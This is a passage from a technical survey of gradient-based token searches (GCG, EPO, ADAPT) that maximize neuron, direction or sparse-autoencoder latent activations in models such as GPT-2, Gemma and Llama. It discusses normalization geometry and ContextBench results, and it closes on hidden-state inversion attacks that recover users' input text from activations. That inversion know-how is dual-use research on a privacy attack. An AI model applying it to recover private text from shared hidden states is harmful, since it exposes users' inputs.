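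The term in brackets is $\tilde{v}$ without its component along the current state. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to $x$, so lengthening the state without changing its direction does not increase the objective. The gradient is also proportional to $1/\|\tilde{x}\|$, and it is zero at the maximum, where $\tilde{x}$ already points along $\tilde{v}$.

For the state (10, 10, 2, 2) in the table, the formula gives $(0.125, -0.125, 0, 0)$. Lowering the second coordinate helps as much as raising the first, even though $v$ is zero in the second coordinate. At (5, 5, 1, 1), which has the same direction but half the length, the gradient is twice as large.

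The shrinkage reflects the fact that longer states are harder to turn. Adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle turns a state of length 10 by 27° but one of length 100 by only 3°. Pre-norm transformers normalize the input of each block. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, a 2026 paper on how very large activations develop during training, argues that the size of the residual stream in these models matters little in the forward pass but a good deal in the backward pass, which computes gradients.

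In plain GCG, the shrinkage multiplies every token's gradient score by the same number, so the order of the tokens and the shortlist stay the same. The missing component changes the shortlist because tokens that would mainly lengthen the state rank lower. The shrinkage does affect EPO, whose gradient includes the fluency penalty. When the hidden state is long, alignment makes up a smaller share of that gradient, so fluency has more influence on which tokens the search tries.

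### Two readings of μ and σ

Thompson and colleagues don't define the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in their objective. They describe it as the alignment of "the normalized residual stream" with $v$, which suggests LayerNorm's own statistics, computed afresh for each hidden state. The ceiling and the 84° angle both assume this. But the same formula could also refer to statistics over a dataset, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate $j$. In that case

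$$f = \sum_j \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\,v_j = \sum_j \frac{v_j}{\sigma_j}\,x_j - \text{constant}.$$

This is an ordinary projection onto a direction with coordinates $v_j/\sigma_j$. It has no upper bound, its gradient with respect to the hidden state is the same for every prompt, and a hidden state with a larger norm can score higher at the same angle. Coordinates that vary less get more weight. If two coordinates of $v$ are equal but the standard deviations of the hidden state there are 0.1 and 10, a change of one unit in the first counts 100 times as much as in the second.

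Someone reproducing the experiment could therefore end up running either a cosine search or a projection search. The reported results fit both, and the z-scores don't distinguish between them because any constant offset or overall scale cancels out.

The two kinds of statistics also differ in whether a model can undo the normalization. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) makes this point by comparing LayerNorm with batch normalization, which uses statistics shared by all vectors. A model can undo batch normalization by learning the right scale and shift for each coordinate, but a fixed set of learned numbers can't undo LayerNorm, because every hidden state has its own mean and standard deviation.

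### Learned gains and RMSNorm

A real LayerNorm ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain and adding a learned shift. If $y$ is the normalized state, $\alpha$ the gains and $\beta$ the shifts, the next block receives $\alpha \odot y + \beta$, where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The projection of this vector on $v$ is

$$(\alpha \odot y + \beta)\cdot v = (\alpha \odot v)\cdot y + \beta \cdot v.$$

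The last term is constant, so searching for $v$ after the gains is the same as searching for $\alpha \odot v$ before them, which can be quite a different direction. For example, with two coordinates, gains of 2 and 0.5 turn $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 0.5)$, which is 31° away.

Without the gains, all normalized states lie on a sphere. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that with gains, the outputs still lie on a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. Otherwise they lie on an ellipsoid, and the upper bound on the score depends on the direction of $v$ as well as its length.

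Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and recorded every hidden state before and after normalization. The table gives their results for six of the models at the normalization layer before each attention block. It also lists $\sqrt{d}$, the length a normalized state would have without gains and shifts.

| Model | √d | Mean length before | Longest state before | Mean length after | Mean angle between the two |
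|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40 | 237 | 7,186 | 21 | 30° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45 | 812 | 5,962 | 7 | 49° |
| Pythia-1.4B | 45 | 78 | 1,374 | 46 | 12° |
| Pythia-6.9B | 64 | 216 | 3,119 | 80 | 11° |
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 44 | 3,288 | 26 | 17° |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 12 | 549 | 29 | 20° |

Because normalization changes a vector's direction by these angles, a direction computed before normalization shouldn't serve as a target after it, or vice versa. In GPT-Neo, a hidden state that pointed exactly along $v$ before the normalization layer would typically have a cosine of only about 0.66 with it afterwards. The angle can also differ between normalization layers in the same model. In Pythia-6.9B, it averages 11° for the normalization before attention and 29° for the one before the MLP.

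The gains also differ between layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that in Llama-2 7B they change with depth in both size and direction. The same vector $v$, read after the gains at two layers, therefore corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream at each.

RMSNorm, which Llama uses, does not subtract the mean, so $x$ and $v$ replace $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{v}$ in the formulas and the score becomes $\sqrt{d}\,\|v\|\cos(x, v)$. This usually makes little difference. Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states are on average nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector in six of the seven models, so subtracting the mean barely changes them. The exception is GPT-2 XL, where the average angle is 101° and subtracting the mean at that angle removes about 4% of the squared length.

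Where to read the target depends on the question. The next block receives the state after the gains. A direction that is supposed to matter to many later layers is better read before the gains, since each layer has its own gains. Normalizing without gains also keeps the activation's length out of the score. The raw projection makes sense when the absolute amount matters, for instance when a researcher wants a prompt to have the same effect as adding a particular vector to the residual stream.

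### Hidden states get longer with depth

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so hidden states should grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates this growth by treating the layer outputs as independent random vectors of length 1. The sum of $L$ such vectors has an expected squared length of $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. For the next layer to have as much influence as all the earlier ones combined, its output would also need to be about $\sqrt{L}$ long. Later layers can therefore gain influence by adding longer vectors, which makes the residual stream grow even faster.

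In GPT-2 XL, the norm of hidden states grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers, according to the 2023 post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. The post's favored explanation is that normalization makes it easier for a layer to drown out what earlier layers wrote, by writing something slightly larger, than to cancel it. Some models show much more growth than others. Of the seven that Gupta and colleagues studied, growth was especially extreme in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

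In some models, the residual stream grows faster than the vectors the layers add to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts found this in Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). Relative to the length of the residual stream, the added vectors shrink sharply around the middle of the network and grow again only in the last few layers. They suggest that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages later layers from fully compensating for the growth. This makes it harder for later layers to change the residual stream's direction. In a search that uses cosine similarity, moving the target by a layer or two therefore probably matters less in the second half of such a model than in the first.

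Growth in the length of states with depth changes the trade-off between raw projection and fluency. If states are eight times as long at the last layer as at the first, the same cosine gives a raw projection eight times as large, and any given $\lambda$ has an eighth of the influence. A researcher who used the same $\lambda$ at every layer might conclude that late layers respond mainly to gibberish, when the fluency term had only become weaker relative to the projection. Normalizing the state first avoids this. Within one search, the growth doesn't affect which prompt has the largest raw projection, because the search evaluates every candidate at the same layer.

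Length also varies between states at the same layer, which can directly affect the ranking. The longest state that Gupta and colleagues recorded in Pythia-6.9B was 14 times as long as the average over all layers. At that length, a cosine of 0.01 gives a raw projection of 31, while a state of average length would need a cosine of 0.14. Many extreme lengths come from the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports a 310-fold spike at that position in Llama-3.1-8B. Normalization removes the advantage of such states, although a single huge coordinate can still inflate $\sigma$ and shrink all the others.

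### Random and meaningful directions

The results for random vectors may not carry over to directions chosen for a reason, such as the difference of means between texts that show a trait and texts that don't. Suppose the two means are 10 units apart. Switching from an average text without the trait to an average text with it then moves the state by 10 along the difference of means, but typically by only $10/\sqrt{5120}$, or about 0.14, along a random direction in 5,120 dimensions. To score well on a random direction, a prompt probably has to combine many small, unrelated contributions. On the difference of means, it may only have to show the trait, which fluent text can do, so the fluency limit should lower the score less than it does for random directions.

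A difference of means can also include differences unrelated to the trait, such as a difference in the states' lengths. If the average state is $(100, 0)$ without the trait and $(110, 5)$ with it, the difference is $(10, 5)$, which mostly reflects the second state's greater length. Dividing each average by its own length first gives a difference of about $(-0.001, 0.045)$, which lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. These are quite different search targets, though both come from the same texts.

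Experiments that change activations directly give some preliminary evidence that models treat the two kinds of direction differently. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, turning an early hidden state towards a difference of means, such as the one from English to Mandarin, strongly affected a late layer at much smaller angles than turning it towards a random direction did. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. However, these experiments only show how later layers respond once a direction is present, not how easily a prompt can produce it.

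A fairly simple way to test that would be to run EPO on differences of means and on random vectors of the same length, at the same layers, and compare the z-scores with and without the limit on cross-entropy. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would also need a second baseline of ordinary text, because random tokens rarely show any trait. If they barely vary along a direction, almost any prompt that shows the corresponding trait would get a high z-score.

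## A sparse autoencoder latent: searches in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

Random directions are rarely meaningful, and a difference of means requires choosing a trait first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions without needing a trait chosen in advance, and many of them respond to a single recognizable thing each. This makes SAE latents convenient targets for a token search. But each latent has an encoder direction, a decoder direction and an activation cutoff, so "maximize this latent" can describe at least three different searches.

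### From hidden state to latent

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of latent activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds $h$ from that list. If latent $i$ has encoder weights $w_i$, bias $b_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, then

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i, \qquad f_i = \sigma(z_i), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + c$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt state and $c$ is the decoder's bias. As *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) explains, training typically minimizes the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while keeping most activations at zero.

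SAEs differ in the cutoff function $\sigma$. The GPT-2 SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up latents, use ReLU. Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, started from the top-$k$ design.

An inactive latent gives the search no gradient, and most latents are inactive on most tokens. If a latent were active on 0.1% of tokens, and tokens were independent, a random 36-token prompt would have only about a 3.5% chance of activating it on at least one token. Nearly every search would therefore start without a gradient.

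The usual solution is to take the gradient of $z_i$ instead. This gradient, taken with respect to the hidden state, is $w_i$ whether or not the latent is active. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) do this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B, then choose among the candidate prompts by the latent's rank among all latents.

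For an active ReLU or JumpReLU latent, $z_i$ and $f_i$ are equal, so the choice between them doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. The choice can matter for a top-$k$ latent, which must also be among the $k$ largest to be active. Suppose $k = 2$ and the target is the third of three latents. One prompt gives $z = (5, 4, 3)$ and another gives $z = (2, 1, 2.5)$. The first prompt has the higher $z_3$, but the target is active only in the second. Comparing the target's rank in each prompt gives the right answer here, since it is third in the first prompt and first in the second.

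A search on $z_i$ returns a best prompt even for a dead latent, which never activates on any input. Li and colleagues found that the latents with the lowest activations stayed off throughout the search, and they think most of these were dead. It is worth checking whether the winning prompt activates the latent at all.

The length of the hidden state matters too, unless the SAE rescales each state to a fixed length first. If $w_i \cdot h = 4$ and $b_i = -3$, the activation is 1. Doubling the length of $h$ raises the activation to 5, because the bias stays the same. A long hidden state can therefore have an even greater advantage here than with a raw projection.

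### Encoder and decoder directions

A search can target the latent's activation $f_i$, its encoder projection $w_i \cdot h$ or its decoder projection $d_i \cdot h$. The encoder projection is $z_i$ without the bias, so it ranks prompts in the same order as $z_i$. The decoder projection can rank them quite differently.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) explains that the encoder determines when a latent is active, while the latent adds its decoder direction to the residual stream. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) makes a related distinction between a latent that is active on an input and one that influences the model's output.

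The two directions usually differ because an SAE has many more latents than the hidden state has coordinates, so the decoder directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, suppose two latents have decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. An encoder that projected onto $d_1$ would also respond to the second latent. The weights $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ avoid this, since $w_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $w_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$. By the same reasoning, $w_2 = (0, 1.25)$. The example omits the biases, and the first latent is the target.

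| Hidden state | Decoder projection | Encoder projection |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), which is twice $d_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 4), which is five times $d_2$ | **3** | 0 |
| (3, −4) | **3** | **6** |

The second state contains none of the first latent, but its decoder projection is larger than the first state's. A search on the decoder projection can therefore return text that activates a neighboring latent but not the target.

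The encoder has a different weakness. The target is most active on the third state, which the SAE represents worst. That state gets its score of 6 partly by pointing away from $d_2$. The second latent is inactive there, so the SAE rebuilds the state as (6, 0), with a squared error of 25.

### EPO on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B

Shabalin and colleagues ran EPO on SAE latents between May and October 2024 and reported the results in their Alignment Forum post. They began with GPT-2 Small and chose latent 234 in layer 10 only because its digits are consecutive. The latent seems to respond to text about legalizing or decriminalizing things. On the first try, EPO found a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than any corpus example did.

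However, Neuronpedia drew its examples for this SAE from only 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The Pile scan that Thompson and colleagues used for the "example" neuron was about 160 times as large. A larger scan might have found a stronger example for latent 234, so the result shows that EPO works on a latent but not that it beats a thorough corpus search.

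The larger set of experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B Instruct. (Cardoso and colleagues, who cite the post, give the model as Gemma 2 2B.) The search kept eight prompts of 20 tokens and tried 128 candidates for each prompt in each of 750 iterations. This came to 768,000 candidates per latent, ten times as many as in a run by Thompson and colleagues, and took about five minutes. The post includes a sample of 400 random latents and every latent the researchers deliberately chose, except two whose prompts were very offensive.

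These runs used the decoder projection as the score. Shabalin and colleagues chose it because it puts all latents on the same scale, which makes the settings easier to tune. This helps in EPO, where a latent with unusually large activations would otherwise outweigh the fluency penalty. But the scores aren't comparable with Neuronpedia's activations, so the Gemma runs don't establish whether the search found higher activations than the corpus examples. The post describes the difference as a missing bias and scaling factor, but the encoder and decoder directions can also differ.

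The prompts mostly matched the kind of text in the corpus examples, including for fairly abstract latents, such as one for antonyms and one for translating out of English. One exception was latent 10681, which the researchers had taken to mean that something is prohibited. Its prompts were more about meetings, and they concluded that their first reading was wrong.

Many of the latents seemed to depend only on the few tokens just before the one where they were active. For these latents, the fluency penalty determines most of a 20-token prompt. Shabalin and colleagues note that a higher penalty makes this filler more readable but doesn't help explain the latent. A reader who doesn't know this could easily look for meaning in the filler. Changing one token at a time, as Thompson and colleagues did for their neurons, would show where the filler ends.

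### The stray "shenan"

Latent 5373 responds to a token that repeats several times. One of its highest-scoring prompts contains the fragment "shenan", which doesn't repeat. Shabalin and colleagues think the search probably picked it because of the direction's direct effect on the output logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. The direct effect on a token's logit is the dot product of the decoder direction with that token's vector in the output layer. They saw something similar with a latent for "hmm". One of its prompts contained "unwarran", another fragment whose logit that latent's direction raises.

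This explanation is plausible for Gemma in particular, because the model uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to compute logits. If the decoder direction points partly along the vector for "shenan", putting that token in the prompt immediately adds some of the direction to the residual stream, so the decoder projection can rise even if the latent stays inactive. However, it is unclear how much of the original embedding remains by layer 12, and the later layers could have produced the effect another way.

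The post treats such tokens as something to watch for, not necessarily as a bug. I think whether they are a problem depends on the purpose of the search. If the goal is text that moves the hidden state along the decoder direction, the search has succeeded, but its result may mislead someone who wants to know when the latent is active. The simplest check is to run the SAE's encoder on the prompt and see whether removing "shenan" lowers $f_i$.

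### Two latents at once

Shabalin and colleagues also tried to activate two GPT-2 latents on the same token. They paired latent 234 with latent 17165, which responds to Wonder Woman. EPO could not raise both with the fluency penalty at a reasonable weight. When they made the penalty very small, the search found prompts on which both latents were high, though neither reached its maximum.

A few minutes of writing prompts by hand also failed. One prompt about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis ended in "Wonder-weed". In that word, the legalization latent was active only on "weed" and the Wonder Woman latent only on "Wonder-".

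They tried a sum, a minimum and a maximum before settling on the score that rewards balance, which in full is

$$\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a + s)^{0.1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(b + s)^{0.1}\Big)^{10}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two activations and $s$ is the offset. The offset gives a latent a gradient even when its value is somewhat below zero. For instance, with $s = 2$, $a = -1$ and $b = 5$, the numbers inside the ReLUs are 1 and 7. The gradient for the weaker latent is then $7^{0.9}$, or about 5.8, times that for the stronger one, so the search works mainly on the weaker latent. If $a$ falls below −2, its gradient disappears again.

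This score also weakens the fluency penalty at any given weight. When both shifted activations equal 4, the score is 4,096, and raising both to 4.1 adds about 102. At $\lambda = 20$, that gain would offset an increase of about 5 in cross-entropy, enough to turn ordinary text into gibberish. Using this score with a fluency penalty requires dividing it by about 1,000 first.

Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT with the same kind of score on pairs of latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and succeeded with some of them. In one pair, one latent responds to text about the Marvel films and the other to descriptions of magnets. The best prompt contains "Stark magnet", which fits both because Tony Stark is a Marvel character. They also combined the Marvel latent with one for words like "bit", and the magnet latent with one for "syn".

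They report success when one latent is active on a particular token and the other over a wide stretch of text. Two latents that each respond only to particular tokens may be impossible to combine at one position. This would explain the trouble with "Wonder-weed", although three successful pairs are not much evidence, and the paper gives no activations for them. The problem also depends on the rule for combining positions. A search that took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt would accept "Wonder-weed", but it would only find text that mentions both topics, not a hidden state that contains both latents.

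### ContextBench

The 2024 post covers many latents but doesn't compare search methods. Graham and colleagues do so in ContextBench, which they released in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its SAE task contains 205 latents, 102 from Gemma 2 2B and 103 from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose them by hand from the middle and later layers, excluding any active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens.

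Each EPO search started from three random pieces of web text, used prompts of 36 tokens and ran for 150 iterations. The benchmark also tests two variants of EPO. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o rewrites the prompts every 50 iterations. In EPO-Inpainting, every 15 iterations, the search keeps the most strongly activating tokens and a random selection of the others, and LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, replaces the rest. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote prompts without access to the model's internals, using each latent's corpus examples and Neuronpedia label.

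The main comparison counts only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Graham and colleagues chose this window to match human text, and excluded values below 3 because such low values often come from repeating a word. Five people rated the fluency of 80 passages from another task in the benchmark, and their average ratings followed cross-entropy closely (rank correlation 0.94).

Even so, a prompt can be quite garbled and still pass the ContextBench filter, whose upper limit is a cross-entropy of 9. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, compared with about 400 for the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues use for ordinary text. The comparison is rough because the two limits come from different models and prompt lengths.

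The detailed results cover only the 102 Gemma latents. The win rates in the main text are almost identical to the detailed ones, so they probably leave out the Llama latents too. The score in the table is the latent's highest activation on any token of the prompt, divided by its highest activation in the corpus.

| Method | Mean score within the window | Share of latents where it beat the corpus examples | Outputs within the window |
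|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% | 831 of 968 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% | 811 of 948 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% | 754 of 838 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% | 124 of 306 |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | – | 803 of 1,011 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17% | 261 of 612 |

The gap between EPO and the corpus is large and consistent, but the differences among the three EPO methods are much less certain. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57%, with an interval from 47.4% to 66.3%, which includes 50%, or no difference.

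I would not take the mean scores literally. Scores are divided by the corpus maximum, so no corpus example should score above 1, but one scores 35.38. Some scores are also negative, which is impossible after JumpReLU. The most likely explanation is that the search measured $z_i$ and the corpus maximum came from a separate calculation. The win rates are more reliable, because dividing two scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

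### Which latents are easy to activate

ContextBench sorts its latents by density (how often the latent is active), vocabulary diversity (how many different words activate it) and locality (whether it is active on single tokens or over longer stretches). Cardoso and colleagues later turned these into formulas. They define locality as the highest activation in a passage divided by the sum of all activations in that passage. For example, activations of (0, 8, 0, 0) give a locality of 1, and (2, 2, 2, 2) give 0.25.

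Vocabulary diversity made the biggest difference in ContextBench. All three EPO methods scored higher on latents that respond to many words, GCG improved only modestly, and GPT-4o and the corpus examples stayed low. This makes sense if a search succeeds by combining triggers. For a latent that responds only to "off", the corpus already contains the trigger in many contexts, so there is less for a search to discover.

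The results by category support this. Graham and colleagues divide the latents into 27 categories, one for each combination of low, medium and high on the three measures. An EPO method found the highest-scoring prompt in 24 of them. The other three categories all have low vocabulary diversity, and their best prompts came from the corpus in two cases and from GPT-4o in one. But some categories contain only two latents, and one of the three exceptions depends on the dubious score of 35.38.

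Among latents with low vocabulary diversity, an analysis of variance found no clear difference between methods (p = 0.30), but a rank-based test found a very clear one. This disagreement would be expected if a few extreme scores dominate the averages.

Every method scored much higher on latents that span several tokens than on those that respond to one. The gain from a few tokens to whole passages was smaller, and EPO-Assist scored slightly lower on whole passages. Scores were highest for latents of medium density, and Graham and colleagues suspect that high-density latents are noisier.

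### How the scoring rule changes the best method

When Graham and colleagues replaced the maximum activation with the mean over the prompt, the ranking of the methods changed. GCG beat EPO on 6% of latents with the maximum and on 68% with the mean, again counting only prompts in the cross-entropy window. EPO-Inpainting was the best method with the maximum, but with the mean it did no better than the corpus examples.

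One possible reason is repetition. Repeating a trigger barely raises the maximum activation, but each occurrence can raise the mean. Repetition also makes text more predictable, so it could bring an otherwise garbled GCG prompt into the cross-entropy window. Graham and colleagues found a cluster of GCG prompts with high mean activations and fairly low cross-entropy, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

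Cardoso and colleagues also found that GCG did better than EPO, but they used a different scoring rule. They compared methods by the latent's activation at the last token and ignored fluency. On 486 Gemma 2 2B latents from six layers, GCG beat EPO 63% of the time, and ADAPT beat GCG 70% of the time. BEAST, a search that adds tokens from the model's own predictions without using gradients, did better than GCG in the last layers and worse in the first layers.

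The fluency window doesn't fully explain the disagreement about GCG and EPO, since EPO has a higher mean than GCG in ContextBench even without the window (3.33 against 2.18). Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent prompts and kept the best. In ContextBench, GCG worked on one prompt at a time while EPO kept eight. The apparent difference between the algorithms is therefore partly due to how much each one could explore.

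### The claim to be first

Graham and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply such techniques to SAE latents in language models, but the 2024 post had already applied EPO to latents in two models, and it links to an even earlier example. When Thompson and colleagues introduced EPO, they named SAE latents as a promising next target because neurons often have several meanings.

The claim directly follows the two EPO variants in the paper's list of contributions, so it may refer only to those. If so, it is true but not very informative. The paper's separate claim to be the first benchmark for activating latents with fluent text is more informative, and the 2024 post doesn't contradict it. The post showed that the search could work on latents, and ContextBench made it possible to compare methods on the same latents.

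### Do the labels still hold?

A latent's label usually comes from the corpus examples that activate it most strongly. A token search tests the latent on text that may be very different from that corpus. If the search finds a prompt that doesn't fit the label, the label could be wrong, or the SAE may not work properly on such text.

Some labels are wrong or too narrow. In ContextBench, Neuronpedia's label for one latent misled GPT-4o, while EPO found that the latent mostly responds to the number "1". For another latent, the corpus examples suggested recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past. Neither case requires strange text. A better label would cover both the corpus examples and the new prompts.

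The harder case is a prompt that activates the latent for reasons unrelated to any sensible label. SAE training only rewards accurate reconstruction on the training data, so nothing prevents a latent from being highly active on a state like (3, −4) in the earlier example. This is why the choice of training data matters. Some SAEs are trained without the first token of every text, so their latents may mean little on that token.

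Cardoso and colleagues had three people compare GCG prompts with the explanations and corpus examples of 60 latents, and rate how clearly each prompt showed the expected pattern. Ratings correlated with activation at 0.65, and most prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum were interpretable even without a fluency penalty. One rater was an author, and the authors wrote the explanations, but the result would still be hard to explain if extreme activations were mostly artifacts. It is less reassuring about prompts with lower activations, where Cardoso and colleagues expect more interference from other latents.

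A set of labels may also be less reliable than each label alone. When Li and colleagues replaced one word in a text with a synonym, about 30% of the most active latents changed, but none of the individual latents they tracked switched on or off. A list of a prompt's active latents is therefore likely to change with the wording, even if each latent's label is accurate.

One check would be to measure how well the SAE reconstructs the hidden state of each winning prompt, which takes little more than one pass through the SAE. If the error is no larger than for ordinary text, a surprising activation is better evidence against the latent's label. If the error is much larger, the SAE may be operating outside the range where its latents are meaningful. Neither ContextBench nor ADAPT reports this error.

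## A full hidden state: recovering the input text of GPT-2

A search on a latent tries to raise a single number, which many unrelated prompts can do. Matching a full hidden state is more demanding because the search has to reproduce every coordinate, and GPT-2 Small has 768. If the state came from a real text, that text gives zero error, so a researcher who kept the text can check whether the search found it.

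Researchers call this problem hidden-state inversion, and many study it because of privacy. When several machines run a model together, they can send each other hidden states instead of text, on the assumption that nobody can turn the states back into words. Słowikowski and Majewski tested this assumption on GPT-2 Small in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026).

### Do different texts always give different states?

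A perfect match identifies the text only if no other text produces the same state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely produce different states, even if one compares only the state of the last token. This holds even though some parts of a transformer are not injective, meaning that different inputs can give the same output. LayerNorm, for example, discards the mean and length of its input. But a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, so a collision would require two particular prompts to produce exactly the same state.

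The theorem has several conditions:

- Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and every block has at least one attention head.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that it equals a convergent power series around each point. GELU and LayerNorm qualify, but ReLU doesn't because of its corner at zero.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
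- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with zero volume, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different last states. They then show that a gradient descent step can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so training preserves the result.

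One can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem as stated covers ordinary and mini-batch gradient descent but not Adam, the optimizer that developers usually use to train language models. It also gives no minimum distance between states, so two states could in principle differ by less than a computer's rounding error.

The measured distances are therefore as important as the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at a threshold of 0.000001. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. They report more than 343 billion pairs per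 model for this second test. That figure fits Gemma's vocabulary, but the same counting method gives only about 13 billion pairs for GPT-2's smaller vocabulary.

### One state for each position

Both papers give the search the hidden states at all positions of one layer, which makes the problem much easier. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so the search can try tokens there until it finds one that reproduces the state. Once the first token is known, the state at position 2 depends on only one unknown token, and the search can continue this way through the prompt. For ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most 502,570 trials, whereas searching for all ten tokens at once would mean considering about $10^{47}$ prompts.

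SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, uses gradients to choose the order in which it tries tokens. It replaces the unknown token's embedding with a continuous vector and adjusts the vector to bring the resulting state closer to the target. After each adjustment, it tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. It continues until a token reproduces the target state within a small tolerance, searching the entire vocabulary if necessary.

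The tolerance must be less than half the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens would produce at that position, so that at most one token can pass. The correct token still passes if the target contains noise no larger than the tolerance.

SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took about 65 minutes per prompt. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to four bits, SIPIT recovered 50 shorter prompts perfectly, testing roughly 270 tokens per position, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

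### Fitting a stand-in before choosing a token

Słowikowski and Majewski also go from left to right, but they finish the continuous search at each position before testing any real tokens there:

1. Put a continuous stand-in after the tokens recovered so far. In the main runs it starts as all zeros.
2. Run the model and compute the mean squared error between its last-layer state at this position and the target state.
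3. Adjust the stand-in with Adam to lower the error. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error falls below 0.0001 or the budget of $K$ steps runs out.
4. List the $C$ tokens whose embeddings are closest to the stand-in.
5. Run the model on these tokens in order, and accept the first whose own error is below a threshold. If none passes, take the closest token anyway.
6. Add the token to the recovered text and move to the next position.

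The algorithm here chooses one token per position and never goes back, so a mistake remains in the text while the algorithm tries to recover the later tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), by contrast, always works with a complete prompt of real tokens and can change any of them at any time.

Continuous vectors worked badly when Poerner and colleagues and Baeumel and colleagues used them to maximize activations, because the vectors ended up far from any word. They are better suited to matching a given activation, because the correct token's embedding already gives zero error and no other vector can do better. But other vectors may fit almost as well. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that in large models many different input vectors give similar activations, and that most of these vectors correspond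 to meaningless text. They added a constraint to keep the vectors near real embeddings, then chose real tokens by checking them against the activations. With activations from about three quarters of the way through Llama-65B, this method recovered 88.4% of tokens on one dataset, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method.

### What the GPT-2 experiments found

Each prompt was 10 tokens long and came from either Wikipedia or C4, a large collection of web pages. A recovery counted as exact only if all 10 tokens were correct.

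| Setting | Text | Steps K | Candidates C | Prompts | Exact recovery | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.1 |
| Fast | C4 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | **97.5%** | 27.5 |

The rise from 66.9% to 97.5% came with both more candidates and a doubled step budget. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute it to the candidates and conclude that most errors were near misses, but the extra steps probably account for a good part of the improvement. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates throughout, exact recovery rose from about 14% with 250 steps to 84% with 2,000 steps. "Near miss" is also a generous description when the candidate list contains a fifth of the vocabulary. If the list contained the whole vocabulary and the threshold were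 strict enough, step 5 would find the right token even if the stand-in were useless.

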